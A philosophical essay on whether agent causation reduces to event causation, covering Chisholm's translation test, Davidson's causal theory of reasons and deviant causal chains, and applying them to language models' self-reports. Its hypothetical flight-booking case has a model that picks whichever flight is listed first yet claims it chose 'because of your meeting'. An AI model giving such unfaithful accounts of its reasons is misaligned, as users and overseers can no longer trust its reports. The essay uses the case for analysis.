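# Whether agent causation can be reduced to mechanism, and what that means for AI systems' reports of acting for reasons

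## Agents, events and mechanisms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. People routinely describe agents as causes, as in "Jones killed his uncle" or "The pilot landed the plane". Scientists and most present-day philosophers instead describe causes as events, such as a spark, a drop in pressure or the firing of a nerve cell. The philosophical problem of agent causation is how causation by agents relates to causation by events. The problem now also arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots and automated assistants, which write sentences such as "I chose this one because it was cheaper". Engineers can in principle inspect the whole computation that produced such a sentence.

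### Events and substances

An event is something that happens, such as a smile, a wedding or an explosion. Because this leaves "happens" unexplained, philosophers usually sharpen the definition by contrasting events with physical objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) collects the standard contrasts. Objects such as stones exist, while events such as explosions occur. A stone has fairly clear boundaries in space but a vague beginning in time, while an explosion starts and stops at fairly definite moments but has vague boundaries in space. Stones can move, but explosions cannot. A stone is also wholly present at every moment it exists, whereas a wedding takes up time by having stages, such as the vows and the speeches. Quine and Lewis, among others, rejected this last contrast. They thought that objects extend through time just as they extend through space, which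 would make a stone something like an event in which very little changes. The ordinary distinction is mostly enough for the dispute about agents.

In *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”*, Clarke uses "substance" broadly, to mean a thing that has properties, is not itself a property of anything else, and persists through change. A wrecking ball, a cupful of water and a person are all substances in this sense. A computer running a program presumably is too, although it is less clear which thing to count as the substance when copies of one model run on a thousand machines at once.

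Event causation is one event or state bringing about another, as when a flood causes a dam to break. Substance causation is a thing bringing something about, as when water dissolves sugar. Agent causation is a narrower kind, in which an agent brings something about by exercising a capacity to act purposively. If a crowd shoves a man through a shop window, he is an agent and he breaks the glass, but this is not agent causation because he has not exercised that capacity.

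### The everyday claim and the fundamental claim

Hardly anyone disputes that agents cause things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* points out that anyone who thinks control over action is a causal matter can accept this, just as everybody accepts that the sun causes sunburn. The dispute is over whether agent causation is fundamental, meaning that it neither reduces to causation by events or states nor is realized in it. Robert Kane, who explains free will through events, accepts that agents make choices and form their own characters, but he denies that agent causation is fundamental. Clarke concludes that if the term is used loosely, everyone may claim to be an agent-causalist. An argument that agents cause things therefore doesn't by itself show that agent causation is fundamental.

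To see what a reduction would look like, take a schema that Clarke discusses:

*A thing s causes an event e₂ if and only if some event e₁ involves s, and e₁ causes e₂.*

On the simplest reading, an event "involves" a thing when it is a change in that thing. The ball knocks down the wall because the ball's swing causes the wall to collapse. This is a decent first attempt at an account of substance causation, but it fails as an account of agent causation. If a crowd shoves a man through a window, his hitting the glass is an event that involves him and causes the breakage, but he has not acted. The account needs a further condition that distinguishes acting from being shoved without presupposing the idea of acting.

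A conceptual reduction of agent causation would meet that demand by giving the meaning of agent-causal statements in terms that do not presuppose agency. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned the demand into a challenge, the translation test. An ontological reduction is the claim that each case of agent causation consists in causation by events or states, whether or not anyone can translate the statements. Clarke stresses that studying meanings cannot establish the ontological claim; any grounds for it come from the metaphysics of causation.

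The ontological claim can also be true when translation fails. Every checkmate consists in some arrangement of wood, plastic or pixels, yet nobody could define checkmate in those terms. Philosophers call this relation realization, a one-way dependence in which a higher-level process consists in a lower-level process that suffices for it. Because very different processes can realize the same thing, there may be no simple formula that defines it in lower-level terms.

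Reducing agent causation to events is different from eliminating it. An eliminativist denies that agents cause anything, and treats "Jones killed his uncle" roughly as most people now treat reports of a witch's curse. A reductionist still says that Jones killed his uncle, but holds that his doing so consisted in certain events and was, as Clarke puts it, "nothing over and above" them. Similarly, a chemist who explains how water dissolves sugar has not shown that water fails to dissolve it. People easily forget this when the agent is a machine, because an explanation of how the machine works tends to sound like evidence that it doesn't really act.

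### Chisholm's argument of 1964

Chisholm (1964) gives the classic modern reason for wanting more than an event-based account, even if such an account preserves Jones's deed. In *Human Freedom and the Self*, a lecture at the University of Kansas, he begins with responsibility and asks what sort of cause it requires, using the example of one man shooting another.

1. If the man is responsible for the shot, the shot was up to him. There was a moment at which he could have fired and could also have refrained.
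2. If he could have refrained, then no event outside his power caused him to fire. Had a second man forced his finger onto the trigger, or hypnotized him, he could not have prevented the shot. Chisholm thinks that the man's own beliefs and desires make no difference here. Given the flood and the weak dam, the dam had to break; given a flood of desire and a weak will, the man had to give in, and he is no more responsible than the dam.
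3. If nothing at all caused the shot, and it came out of the blue, then nobody is responsible for it.
4. So where a man is responsible, at least one event in his act has a cause, and that cause is not another event. It can only be the man himself.

One might reply to the second step that the man is responsible for having those desires. Chisholm answers that there must then have been a time when it was in his power to acquire them or not, and the same argument applies to that time. He spends longer on a reply he traces to Jonathan Edwards and G. E. Moore. On their reading, "he could have done otherwise" means only "if he had chosen otherwise, he would have done otherwise", and this can be true even if earlier events determined everything he did. Chisholm objects that the conditional may be true of a man who could not have chosen otherwise. Such a man could not have done otherwise, so the two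 sentences differ in meaning.

He then uses an example from Aristotle's *Physics*, in which a man moves his hand, the hand moves a staff, and the staff moves a stone. The motion of the staff causes the motion of the stone, the motion of the hand causes that of the staff, and events in the brain and muscles cause the motion of the hand. Chisholm calls this causation of one event by another "transeunt" causation. But somewhere in the series, presumably in the brain, there is an event that the man causes and that no other event causes. He calls this causation by the man "immanent" causation.

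Chisholm holds that a man who has never heard of neurons can cause events among them, odd as that may sound. He points out that anyone who picks up a staff also stirs the air and frees some blades of grass, and may know nothing of either. The brain event differs in that it causes the staff's motion rather than resulting from it. When asked what the man's causing of the brain event involves beyond the event itself, Chisholm says that there was nothing the man *did* to cause it; he simply caused it. He adds that nobody can say anything more informative about one event's causing another.

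The argument depends almost entirely on its second step, which anyone who thinks a person can be responsible for an act that his own desires determined will reject. It also leaves out a kind of causation. Chisholm's dam had to break, but a cause need not make its effect inevitable. In one family of theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's reasons cause a decision and make it more probable, but she could still decide the other way until the last moment. Events then cause the decision without determining it, a possibility Chisholm omits when he divides acts into determined and uncaused.

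The argument is also about responsibility, not purposive action in general. A dog digging for a bone acts purposively, but few people hold it responsible. Chisholm allowed that our desires necessitate what we do "perhaps more often than not". So even if the argument succeeded completely, it would establish fundamental agent causation only for a limited class of acts. For those acts, he accepted the drastic consequence that in one strict sense there can be no science of man, since no law lets us infer what a person will undertake from his beliefs, desires and stimuli.

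Chisholm was resisting a long-standing assumption that causes are ordinarily events. Pasnau, in *Who killed the causality of things?*, traces its dominance in English-language philosophy to Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher on whom Chisholm relied most. Reid reserved real causal power for minds and left physics with regular sequences of events. His successors kept the events but dropped the causal power of minds, roughly the opposite of what Reid had wanted. According to the dissertation *Agent Causation*, Chisholm eventually gave up agent causation too, but his 1964 statement remains the natural place to start because it shows so clearly what the strong claim adds.

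### How a language model computes

A mechanism is a set of organized parts whose interactions produce a behaviour. In a language model, the mechanism is the computation that turns input text into output text.

Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the computer combines the incoming numbers with the model's weights, which are stored numbers, typically billions of them, that ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next. Each layer's results are called activations. The computer calculates them anew for each run, and changing one word of the text changes them. While processing one token, the layers can also use activations from earlier tokens, which is how a remark in the first line of a conversation can affect a word forty lines later.

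The last layer yields a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)*

where *zᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting, the temperature, that controls how strongly high scores dominate. If only two tokens were in play, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token would get a probability of about 73% at *T* = 1 and about 88% at *T* = 0.5. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step that engineers call sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. Small hardware effects aside, the same weights, the same text and the same random numbers give the same output. It is hard to see where in this an immanent cause of Chisholm's kind could enter.

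The weights come from training. In the first and largest stage, a program runs the model on a huge amount of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. People wrote most of that text and often explain their choices in it, so the model learns the pattern "I chose this because of that" from them before it has carried out any tasks. In later stages, developers train the model's conduct by supplying examples of good replies or by rewarding outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. This makes the model better at carrying out tasks, and it can also make its explanations more agreeable to read. Neither kind of training normally includes checking an explanation against the computation that led to the choice.

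Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes input for later ones, so this text can affect the answer. But it is still output, and the activations may carry influences that don't appear in it. A model's output affects the world outside the conversation when the surrounding software recognizes a command in it, such as an order to buy a ticket, and carries out that command.

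### A flight for a noon meeting

Suppose a user asks a model to book her a flight and mentions that she has a noon meeting in the destination city. One flight arrives at 10:40, and a cheaper one arrives at 13:10. The model books the 10:40 flight and writes, "I chose it because of your meeting." If she hadn't mentioned the meeting, the model would have booked the cheaper flight.

In a second version of the case, the model picks whichever flight is listed first. The 10:40 flight is at the top, so the model books it and writes the same sentence, "I chose it because of your meeting." The user sees exactly what she saw before. But if the two flights were listed in the opposite order, the model would book one that lands seventy minutes after her meeting begins and would still give the same explanation.

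The sentence is a self-report of agency, a system's statement that it chose, intended or did something, or did it for a given reason. It raises three questions. Can anyone translate it into statements that are only about events and use no word like "chose"? Is the right sort of computation enough to make it true, or does its truth also require something else, such as immanent causation in Chisholm's sense? And would the model have written something different if something different had led to the booking? In the variant, it would not have. The original case does not settle this, because a model that had merely learned to mention meetings whenever a user does would have written the same words.

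## Chisholm's translation test

In his translation test, Chisholm challenges philosophers who reject irreducible agent causation to restate a sentence such as "Jones killed his uncle" in terms of event causation alone. The restatement can't use words like "killed", "did" or "chose", which already imply an agent. It must also mean the same as the original, so it fails if there is any possible case in which only one of the two is true.

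In 1978 the journal *Philosophia* published several papers on Chisholm's work together with his answers. Goldman's *Chisholm's Theory of Action*, an after-dinner speech at a conference on Chisholm, complained that Chisholm had never said what agent causation is. Thalberg (1978), in *Agent causality and reasons for acting*, could not see how Chisholm's agents act for reasons. Chisholm (1978) responded in the forty-page *Comments and replies*. By then he had long been using failed translations to argue against his opponents. An example from his 1964 lecture shows how the method works.

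### "He could have done otherwise"

Chisholm objects to Edwards and Moore's translation of "he could have done otherwise" as "if he had chosen otherwise, he would have done otherwise". He tests it on a murderer who could not have decided against shooting. The "if" sentence is true of the murderer, since he would have held his fire if he had decided to, but the "could" sentence is false. Adding "and he could have chosen otherwise" repairs the translation but brings back the word "could", which the translation was supposed to explain.

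In the first of two replies, Goldman doubts that the "could" sentence is false in every sense. A lump of sugar sealed in a vault could not have been immersed in water, but in an ordinary sense it could still have dissolved, because it would have dissolved if someone had immersed it. So even if something necessary for an event could not have happened, it doesn't always follow that the event itself could not have happened. Goldman concludes that Chisholm needs independent grounds for thinking that "could" works differently when we speak of agents.

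A woman might be so terrified of spiders that she cannot decide to touch one. She would still touch one if she did decide to, since there is nothing wrong with her hand. She could have touched it in the sense in which the sugar could have dissolved, but most people would say that she couldn't, and would excuse her. Goldman's sense of "could" passes the test, but it is probably not the one that matters for blame.

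Goldman's other reply is stronger: even if this translation fails, another may succeed. For all Chisholm has shown, "he could have done otherwise" might be equivalent to the "if" sentence combined with "he could have chosen otherwise", provided someone can explain the latter compatibly with determinism. Goldman doesn't explain it, and an obvious candidate, "if he had chosen to choose otherwise, he would have", only raises the same question about the earlier choice. But he is right that a counterexample defeats only one proposed translation, and that proving every translation must fail would take a general argument.

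### "Jones killed his uncle"

The same point applies to Jones, so the only way to proceed is to propose a translation, look for a counterexample and repair the translation. A falling rock can kill someone too, but the relevant sense of "kill" here is the one that describes something Jones did, whether or not he meant his uncle to die.

A natural first attempt is the schema that suited the wrecking ball:

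*Some event involving Jones caused his uncle's death.*

In his encyclopedia article *Agent Causation*, the philosopher E. J. Lowe finds this pattern plausible for a bomb that causes a bridge to collapse, but it is much too weak when applied to Jones. Suppose the police arrest Jones for fraud, and his uncle has a fatal heart attack when he reads about it. The arrest involved Jones and caused the death, but Jones didn't kill his uncle.

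One could restrict the event to something that Jones's body does:

*Some movement of Jones's body caused his uncle's death.*

The arrest no longer counts, but a gust of wind could blow Jones off a scaffold and onto his uncle. The movement of his body would then cause his uncle's death, even though Jones had not done anything. The translation also seems to leave out some killings. If Jones is nursing his uncle and deliberately sits still while the time for a vital injection passes, many people would say that Jones killed his uncle, although no movement of his body caused the death.

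The gust example raises the question of how Jones's moving his body differs from his body's merely moving. The difficulty, as Lowe explains, is that the bomb caused the collapse by exploding, but when John raises his arm in the normal way, he doesn't seem to do it by doing anything else. Philosophers call this a basic action. If John did nothing else, it is unclear which event involving him could correspond to the explosion. One old answer is that he willed his arm to rise. Many philosophers doubt that such acts of will exist, and replacing "raised" with "willed" doesn't help the translation, since willing is also something an agent does.

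In *Thing causation*, Baron-Schmitt (2024) thinks that the difficulty rests on an ambiguity in "by". John does not raise his arm by doing anything else *intentionally*, but he does raise it by contracting his muscles. Lowe had suggested the reverse, that you may contract a certain muscle by raising your arm, as when a doctor asks you to contract it. Baron-Schmitt accepts that this may be right in one sense of "by", but thinks there must be another, since a bomb has no intentions and still brings down a building by exploding. In that other sense, the muscle contraction is the event behind the arm-raising, which fills the gap in the chain. However, muscles can also contract in a spasm, so we can't tell from the contraction whether John acted.

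Mainstream causal theories of action therefore look to the agent's mind:

*Jones's beliefs and desires caused a movement of his body, and that movement caused his uncle's death.*

This translation excludes the gust case, since Jones's desires had nothing to do with his fall. It also covers a killing he did not intend. If he is late for work and backs his car over his uncle without looking, his desire to get to work caused the movements that caused the death. As Lowe points out, the onset of a desire is an event that involves Jones but is not one of his actions, so the translation does not openly presuppose agency.

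The translation still leaves several problems unsolved. If Jones talks his uncle into taking up mountaineering and his uncle falls off a cliff, Jones's desires caused him to speak and his words contributed to the death, but he has not killed his uncle. Baron-Schmitt gives a similar example: a man who persuades a friend to take up metalworking causes some metal to melt, but he has not melted any metal. The right mental states may also cause the right movement in the wrong way, as when Jones's wish to shoot makes him so nervous that his finger jerks. And the desires in the translation are usually desires *to do* something. If nobody can explain what it is to want to back out of the drive without using the idea of doing, the translation still relies on agency in its description of the desire.

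It is also unclear how much the beliefs and desires contribute. Thalberg asked how a person's reasons could be anything other than a sufficient cause of what he does, or part of one. Donahue, in *Agency Theory Reconsidered*, answers on Chisholm's behalf that a reason may make an act more likely, or even be necessary for it, without belonging to any set of conditions that guarantees it. If that is right, "his beliefs and desires caused the movement" could be true in every case of killing even if the agent also contributed something. A translation meant to exclude irreducible agent causation would have to mean that the mental states were the whole cause, or at least that no other kind of cause was needed.

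### "The model chose the flight"

We can try the same translations on the model that booked the 10:40 flight. The first is "Some event involving the model caused the booking". Suppose the model's server crashes, and the user gives up and books the 10:40 flight by telephone. The crash involves the model and causes the booking, but the model doesn't choose anything.

A model has no body, so its output is the closest thing it has to a bodily movement. "Some output of the model caused the booking" fails as a translation too. The model might quote a booking command while summarizing an old email, and the surrounding software might run the quoted command by mistake.

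The version that corresponds to beliefs and desires would be that internal states representing the user's wish to arrive by noon and the flights' arrival times caused the output that caused the booking. This excludes the quoted email by relying on the word "represent", which itself needs explaining. A sceptic may also deny that any such state amounts to a belief or a desire.

The translation also runs into difficulty if the model takes whichever flight is listed first. Nothing in the model connects the user's wish with the arrival times, so the translation is false. Yet it would be natural to say that the model chose the flight, though not for the reason it gave. We could loosen the translation and require only that the model have states that represent the available flights and cause the output. But then a ten-line script that sorts flights by price and books the cheapest would probably count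 as choosing too. Some people would accept that the script chooses, and others would call this a figure of speech.

The method depends on agreement about the original sentence. Everyone agrees that Jones did not kill his uncle by being arrested, which is why the arrest is a counterexample. People don't agree in the same way about what the script does, or in many cases about what a language model does. A translation of "the model chose the flight" may therefore be impossible to refute because speakers haven't settled what they mean by the sentence.

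### Chisholm's undefined term

Chisholm did not try to pass his own test. He took the agent-causal expression "S makes it happen that p in the endeavor to make it happen that ..." as primitive, meaning he left it undefined and used it to define others. We can shorten the expression to *M(p, q)*, where *p* is what the agent brings about and *q* is what he is trying to bring about.

Goldman explains it with the example of Smith, who tries to raise his arm without knowing that it is paralysed. On Chisholm's account, Smith's trying means that he makes a certain event happen in his nervous system in the endeavor to make his arm rise. If *M(p, q)* is true, then *p*, the neural event, happens. But *q*, the rising of his arm, need not happen, and in this case it doesn't. Smith also need not know about *p* or intend it, since he may never have heard of neurons.

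A further axiom answers an obvious question. If Smith causes the neural event, what causes his causing it? If nothing does, there is an uncaused event after all. Chisholm's axiom is:

*If M(p, q), then M(M(p, q), q).*

Under the rule, whenever Smith makes something happen in pursuit of a goal, he also makes it happen, in pursuit of the same goal, that he makes that first thing happen. The rule applies to its own result, so with each act the agent causes an endless series of further events. Goldman points out this consequence but sees no clear objection to it in principle.

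Chisholm can define a surprising amount with this expression and ordinary event causation. Suppose Smith raises his arm to catch a friend's attention. He makes his arm rise in the endeavor to bring about three things together: that his arm rises, that his friend notices, and that the rising of his arm helps to cause the noticing. Chisholm can even handle someone who raises his arm in order to contract a muscle, although the contraction comes before the rising. This person wants his making something happen, in trying to raise his arm, to cause the muscle to contract. The trying begins with an earlier neural event, so the cause still comes before the contraction. Chisholm also defines performing a basic act, bringing something about intentionally, doing so in just the way one intended, and having it in one's power to undertake something.

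The expression easily distinguishes the cases involving Jones. If he murders his uncle, he makes his uncle die in the endeavor to make his uncle die. If he backs the car over his uncle, he makes his uncle die in the endeavor to get to work. If the wind blows Jones off the scaffold, there is no endeavor, so there is no killing of the relevant kind. The cases are easy to distinguish because the undefined term already contains the difference between acting and being blown about.

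Even so, two primitives are not enough. Goldman's example is a driver who puts his arm out of the window to signal a turn. Extending the arm is his means of signalling, but it doesn't cause the signal. The two occur at the same time, and a convention rather than a law of nature connects them. Chisholm defined a means as something the agent believes will help cause his end, so to cover this case he would have to add relations other than causation.

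The primitive also covers events that are hard to think of as the agent's doing. *Anscombe's Critique of Chisholm's Theory of Agency* describes an objection by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Suppose that someone has anaesthetized my arm without my knowledge. I try to raise it, and certain nerve fibres fire, but the arm stays still. Anscombe argues that the only ground for saying I made the fibres fire is that their firing had something to do with my wanting or trying to raise my arm. That connection doesn't show that I caused the firing. Chisholm cannot reply by pointing to something I did to the fibres, because he holds that I did nothing to cause the firing.

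Goldman's main complaint is that Chisholm's idea of agent causation remains obscure. Chisholm says that an event the agent causes, unlike one that merely happens, is not uncaused, but this uses the notion he was asked to explain. Chisholm had argued that causation by events is no clearer. Goldman answers that philosophers have at least tried to analyse event causation, in terms of laws, conditions or what would have happened otherwise, whereas Chisholm doesn't offer even a rough analysis of agent causation.

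### Translating in the other direction

Chisholm also had a more ambitious reply. Following Reid, he suggested that we get the concept of a cause from experiencing our own power to bring things about, so we could not understand causation by events unless we already understood causation by agents. Goldman denies this. He says we experience the tendency of our desires and intentions to produce the corresponding effects, which is already event causation. Neither can settle the matter by appealing to experience, since they disagree about how to describe it. But Chisholm's suggestion reverses the burden of the test, because statements about events may be the ones that need translating.

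*Event causation and agent causation* (2001) concludes that reducing event causation to agent causation is more promising than the reverse. It counts things without intentions as agents. Baron-Schmitt develops a similar view, in which the basic form of statement is "A causes B to do something by doing something", as when a bomb causes a building to collapse by exploding. He argues that we can define event causation in terms of such statements, but not vice versa.

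The obvious definition of causation by things, which he takes from Lowe, is:

*A causes B to do β by doing α if and only if A's doing α is an event that causes another event, B's doing β.*

Baron-Schmitt's counterexample takes place in a temple where roughhousing is sacrilege. His friend Quinn shoves him hard and he falls. The single shove is both forceful and sacrilegious, and it causes the fall. The definition therefore implies that Quinn causes him to fall by shoving him sacrilegiously, which is false. Quinn causes the fall by shoving him forcefully, and the same shove in a car park would also have knocked him over. The problem also arises for effects. If Baron-Schmitt's gymnastics lessons enable him to fall gracefully, Quinn's shove causes the graceful fall, but Quinn does not cause him to fall gracefully.

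Definition in the opposite direction needs only a small repair. Baron-Schmitt imagines waving with both hands to a neighbour behind a fence, who sees only his right hand and waves back. He caused her to wave by waving, but his left-handed wave caused nothing. We can say which wave was the cause if we describe what he did precisely enough to pick out a single event, as "waving with the unhidden hand".

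Defenders of event causation can respond to the temple case in at least two ways. First, they can say that the shove caused the fall and that its forcefulness matters only when we *explain* the fall. Baron-Schmitt replies that many ordinary causal statements, such as "he made me fall", would then not be about causation. Second, they can follow Jaegwon Kim and Stephen Yablo, who would distinguish several shoves in the same place at the same time, including Quinn's shoving him forcefully and Quinn's shoving him sacrilegiously. Baron-Schmitt responds by imagining a priest who gasps at the sacrilege. We readily say that Quinn's shove caused both the fall and the gasp, which would be odd if a different shove had caused each. This argument seems to me weaker than the original case. People may speak loosely about which of several shoves they mean, and someone who accepts such finely divided events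 for other reasons can still use them to save the definition.

The same kind of distinction matters for the flight. When the model always picks the first flight listed, and that flight arrives before noon, its output also names a flight that arrives before noon. The order of the list causes the model to name the first flight but does not cause it to name one that arrives before noon, just as Quinn does not cause anyone to fall gracefully. A statement that only identifies which event caused the output misses this difference, which is what makes "because of your meeting" false. A restatement of the model's sentence must therefore mention which features of the situation mattered, or divide events as finely as Kim and Yablo do.

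Bombs and falling stones cause things in Baron-Schmitt's sense just as people do, and he acknowledges that this removes the contrast between persons and the rest of nature that Reid and Chisholm relied on. He is also inclined to think that things always cause by *doing* something. That view rules out Chisholm's man, who causes a brain event without doing anything to cause it.

### What a failed translation proves

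When Chisholm eventually gave up his theory, he seems to have conceded a point about what exists. According to an unsigned online summary, *Roderick Chisholm on Free Will and Causation*, he came to regard agent causation as a subspecies of event causation. An unsigned summary is poor evidence for his precise position, but this one fits the definitions he published in 1995. On those definitions, as Botham sets them out in *Free Will*, a state is anything's having a property, and a substance's having a property always counts as an event. If trying to shoot is a property that Jones has for a moment, then Jones's trying to shoot is an event and can be a cause like any other event.

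If the summary is right, Chisholm conceded that what he had called causation by an agent, rather than by an event, was causation by events of a particular sort. He did not concede that the agent's past determines his acts. Botham stresses that Chisholm worked out his account of partial causes so that many things could influence a free act without guaranteeing it. Chisholm also did not translate the vocabulary of agency into other terms. In a 1995 passage that Botham quotes, he still describes freedom in terms of what an agent is free to "undertake". So someone can hold that every case of agent causation consists in causation by events and still have no definition of "undertake" that avoids the idea of agency.

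Goldman had separated the claim about causation from the claim about translation in 1978. When a stone breaks a window, he says, some event involving the stone, such as its hitting the glass, always causes the breakage too. But he expressly declines to add that a statement about the stone is always shorthand for a statement about such an event. His claim is about what causes the breakage, so it would remain true even if every attempt to translate the sentence failed. Baron-Schmitt thinks the translation does fail, but also allows that causation by things might ultimately consist in fundamental laws or in the overall pattern of particular facts.

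A failed translation of "Jones killed his uncle" therefore shows that a particular list of events and causes doesn't give the sentence's meaning. If every translation failed, nobody could learn what killing is from the vocabulary of event causation alone. That would be a limit on analysis, but it wouldn't show that something besides events was at work when Jones pulled the trigger. Nobody can define checkmate in terms of wood or plastic, but that doesn't make it something added to the pieces on the board. Chisholm needed his argument from responsibility to establish that something besides events was involved. Similarly, if nobody manages to translate "the model chose the flight", it won't follow that anything beyond the computation did the choosing, or that the sentence is false.

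## Acting for a reason

In the model's sentence "I chose it because of your meeting", the word "because" introduces a reason for the booking. That reason may be the wrong one, even if nobody can define "chose" without using the idea of agency. To say what would make it the right one, we need to separate several things that people call reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in its favour, and philosophers call such a fact a normative reason. On the simplest view, it helps to justify the tax whether or not the Chancellor has thought about it. If she knows about it and cares about children's health, she also *has* this reason. But she may be corrupt, and introduce the tax only because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks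 company. The benefit to the company is then her operative reason, the reason for which she acts. "Operative reason" is T. M. Scanlon's term; *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* notes that "motivating reason" is more common.

### Davidson's argument

Before 1963, many philosophers thought that a reason could not be a cause. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" names a cause of Gilbert's kneeling. Donald Davidson did the most to change this view with a 1963 paper, which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

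Davidson says that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude to acts of some kind and believes that his act is of that kind. The attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason, and neither has to be sound. He imagines a passenger who wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. The passenger's desire to reach England and his false belief that the plane would take him there explain why he boarded the plane marked "London".

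A primary reason explains an act only under some descriptions. If you flip a switch to light a room, and thereby alert a prowler you didn't know about, Davidson holds that you have done one thing that can be described in several ways. Your wish for light explains why you flipped the switch but not why you alerted the prowler.

This is not enough, because a person can have a reason for an act and perform the act, but not for that reason. Suppose a man wanted to lose weight, thought that exercise would help, and exercised. He might still have exercised only to impress a neighbour. Saying that he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight rules this out. Davidson explains what "because" adds by arguing that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

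Davidson's opponents thought they could explain the word without causes. A. I. Melden described a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn, knowing that he ought to signal and that this is how to do it. Melden thought we understand the movement once we see it as part of this familiar pattern. Davidson replied that the driver has a reason to raise his arm, but that nothing in the pattern makes it the reason he raised it. The driver could know all this and still have raised his arm only to wave to a friend.

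Melden also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on the light seems logically connected to turning it on. Davidson thought that any such connection held between descriptions of the events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the cause still caused the fire. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré objected that ordinary causes come with laws, while a man who gives in to a threat today might not do so again in the same circumstances. Davidson agreed that no exact laws connect reasons with actions. But a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's paper may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, even though no law relates events by the pages they are reported on. The relevant law describes the same events in other terms, which for a human action might be neurological or physical. So a reason could cause an act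 even if a complete description of the mechanism never mentioned reasons.

### The causal theory

As a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, the resulting theory looks like this:

*An agent does A for reason R if and only if*

1. *R consists of a favourable attitude to acts of some kind and a belief that A is of that kind;*
2. *the agent has this attitude and this belief;*
3. *they cause the movement, or other change, that A consists in; and*
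4. *they cause it in the right way.*

Condition 3 mentions only a movement or other change (for a model, an output) because the theory has to explain what makes such a change an act. Many later versions add an intention between the reason and the movement. Davidson first hoped to do without intentions as separate states, but he changed his mind. Someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never start, so the intention must be distinct from the building.

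Condition 4 is incomplete because it doesn't specify what counts as "the right way". When Davidson wrote the 1963 paper, he believed that someone could describe it without circularity. Ten years later he wrote that he despaired of doing so, because the right attitudes can cause the right movement by the wrong route, which philosophers call a deviant causal chain.

### Deviant causal chains

In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They favour the movement that they cause, so the first three conditions hold. But the climber didn't let go for that reason, since he never chose to let go. Davidson adds that an extra mental step would not rule out such cases. If the want and the belief first caused a desire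 to loosen his hold, that desire could unnerve him in the same way, and so could an intention.

Other causal chains go wrong after the agent has acted. In a case that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Unlike the climber, the gunman acts, because he fires on purpose, but it is doubtful whether he kills on purpose. David Armstrong proposed that for an effect to be intentional, it must come about roughly as the agent reasoned that it would. The gunman's killing doesn't meet this condition, because he expected the bullet to kill the victim and did not foresee the stampede. Davidson was unsure whether this kind of proposal could handle every such case. It also doesn't exclude the climber's case, because the climber may have reasoned only that if his grip loosened, the other man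 would fall, which is what happened.

The causal chain from intention to movement can also run through somebody else's decisions. Christopher Peacocke imagines a neurophysiologist who reads Peacocke's intentions from his brain and decides to produce exactly the motor impulses that will carry them out. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, reports wide agreement that Peacocke would not be acting intentionally. Buckareff quotes John Bishop's explanation that the neurophysiologist decides how the body is to move.

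### Repairing the theory

No intention moves an arm immediately in the strict sense, because nerve signals and muscle contractions always come between. So we can't rule out the climber's case just by requiring that nothing come between his intention and the movement of his hands, as his nervousness does. Alfred Mele therefore suggested a weaker condition, that the intention must not govern the act by producing some *other action* that controls it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains why even this may be too strict. When you raise your arm, you contract your muscles, and on Davidson's view the contracting is itself an action, since you intentionally do something that makes your arm rise. Most ordinary arm movements would then fail Mele's condition. One reply is that the act is your *moving* of the arm, which begins at the first inner stage, and the arm's motion is only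 its result. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to count actions.

Mele's condition also relies on the concept of action, which the theory was supposed to explain. Ruling out intervening actions does not exclude the climber's case either, because an attack of nerves is not an action.

A more popular repair requires that the intention keep guiding the movement until it is complete. When you reach for a cup, for example, you correct the path of your hand as it moves. The climber's intention, if he has one, starts the movement but has no further influence on it. Buckareff calls this role "merely ballistic" and says that most defenders of the causal theory now hold that intentions guide and sustain the movement.

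Guidance is not sufficient either. Suppose a woman's left arm is paralysed and she pushes it along a path with her right arm. Her intention guides the left arm's movement from start to finish, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts that movement as an effect of her action, not an action itself. She moves her left arm on purpose, but only as she might move a lamp. Guidance therefore doesn't distinguish the arm she moves directly from the one she moves by pushing it.

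Whether this repair is circular depends on how one describes the guiding. Buckareff's definition requires that the agent "guides the process" by exercising an executive capacity. He regards agents as organized systems of causal powers, so he may hope to explain this capacity in terms of those powers, but as it stands the definition relies on the idea of an agent's control. A physiologist could describe guidance without that idea. In a model of motor control that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines in its article on agency, the nervous system uses copies of its motor commands to predict how the body will move, compares the predictions with the intended path and with feedback from the senses, and adjusts the movement. But such a loop could also run through the woman's right arm to her left, so the counterexample remains.

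A different repair requires the movement to be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. If the climber had intended to let the rope out slowly, or to release it with only his left hand, his nervousness would still have opened both hands in the same way. The requirement therefore excludes his case without using the idea of agency.

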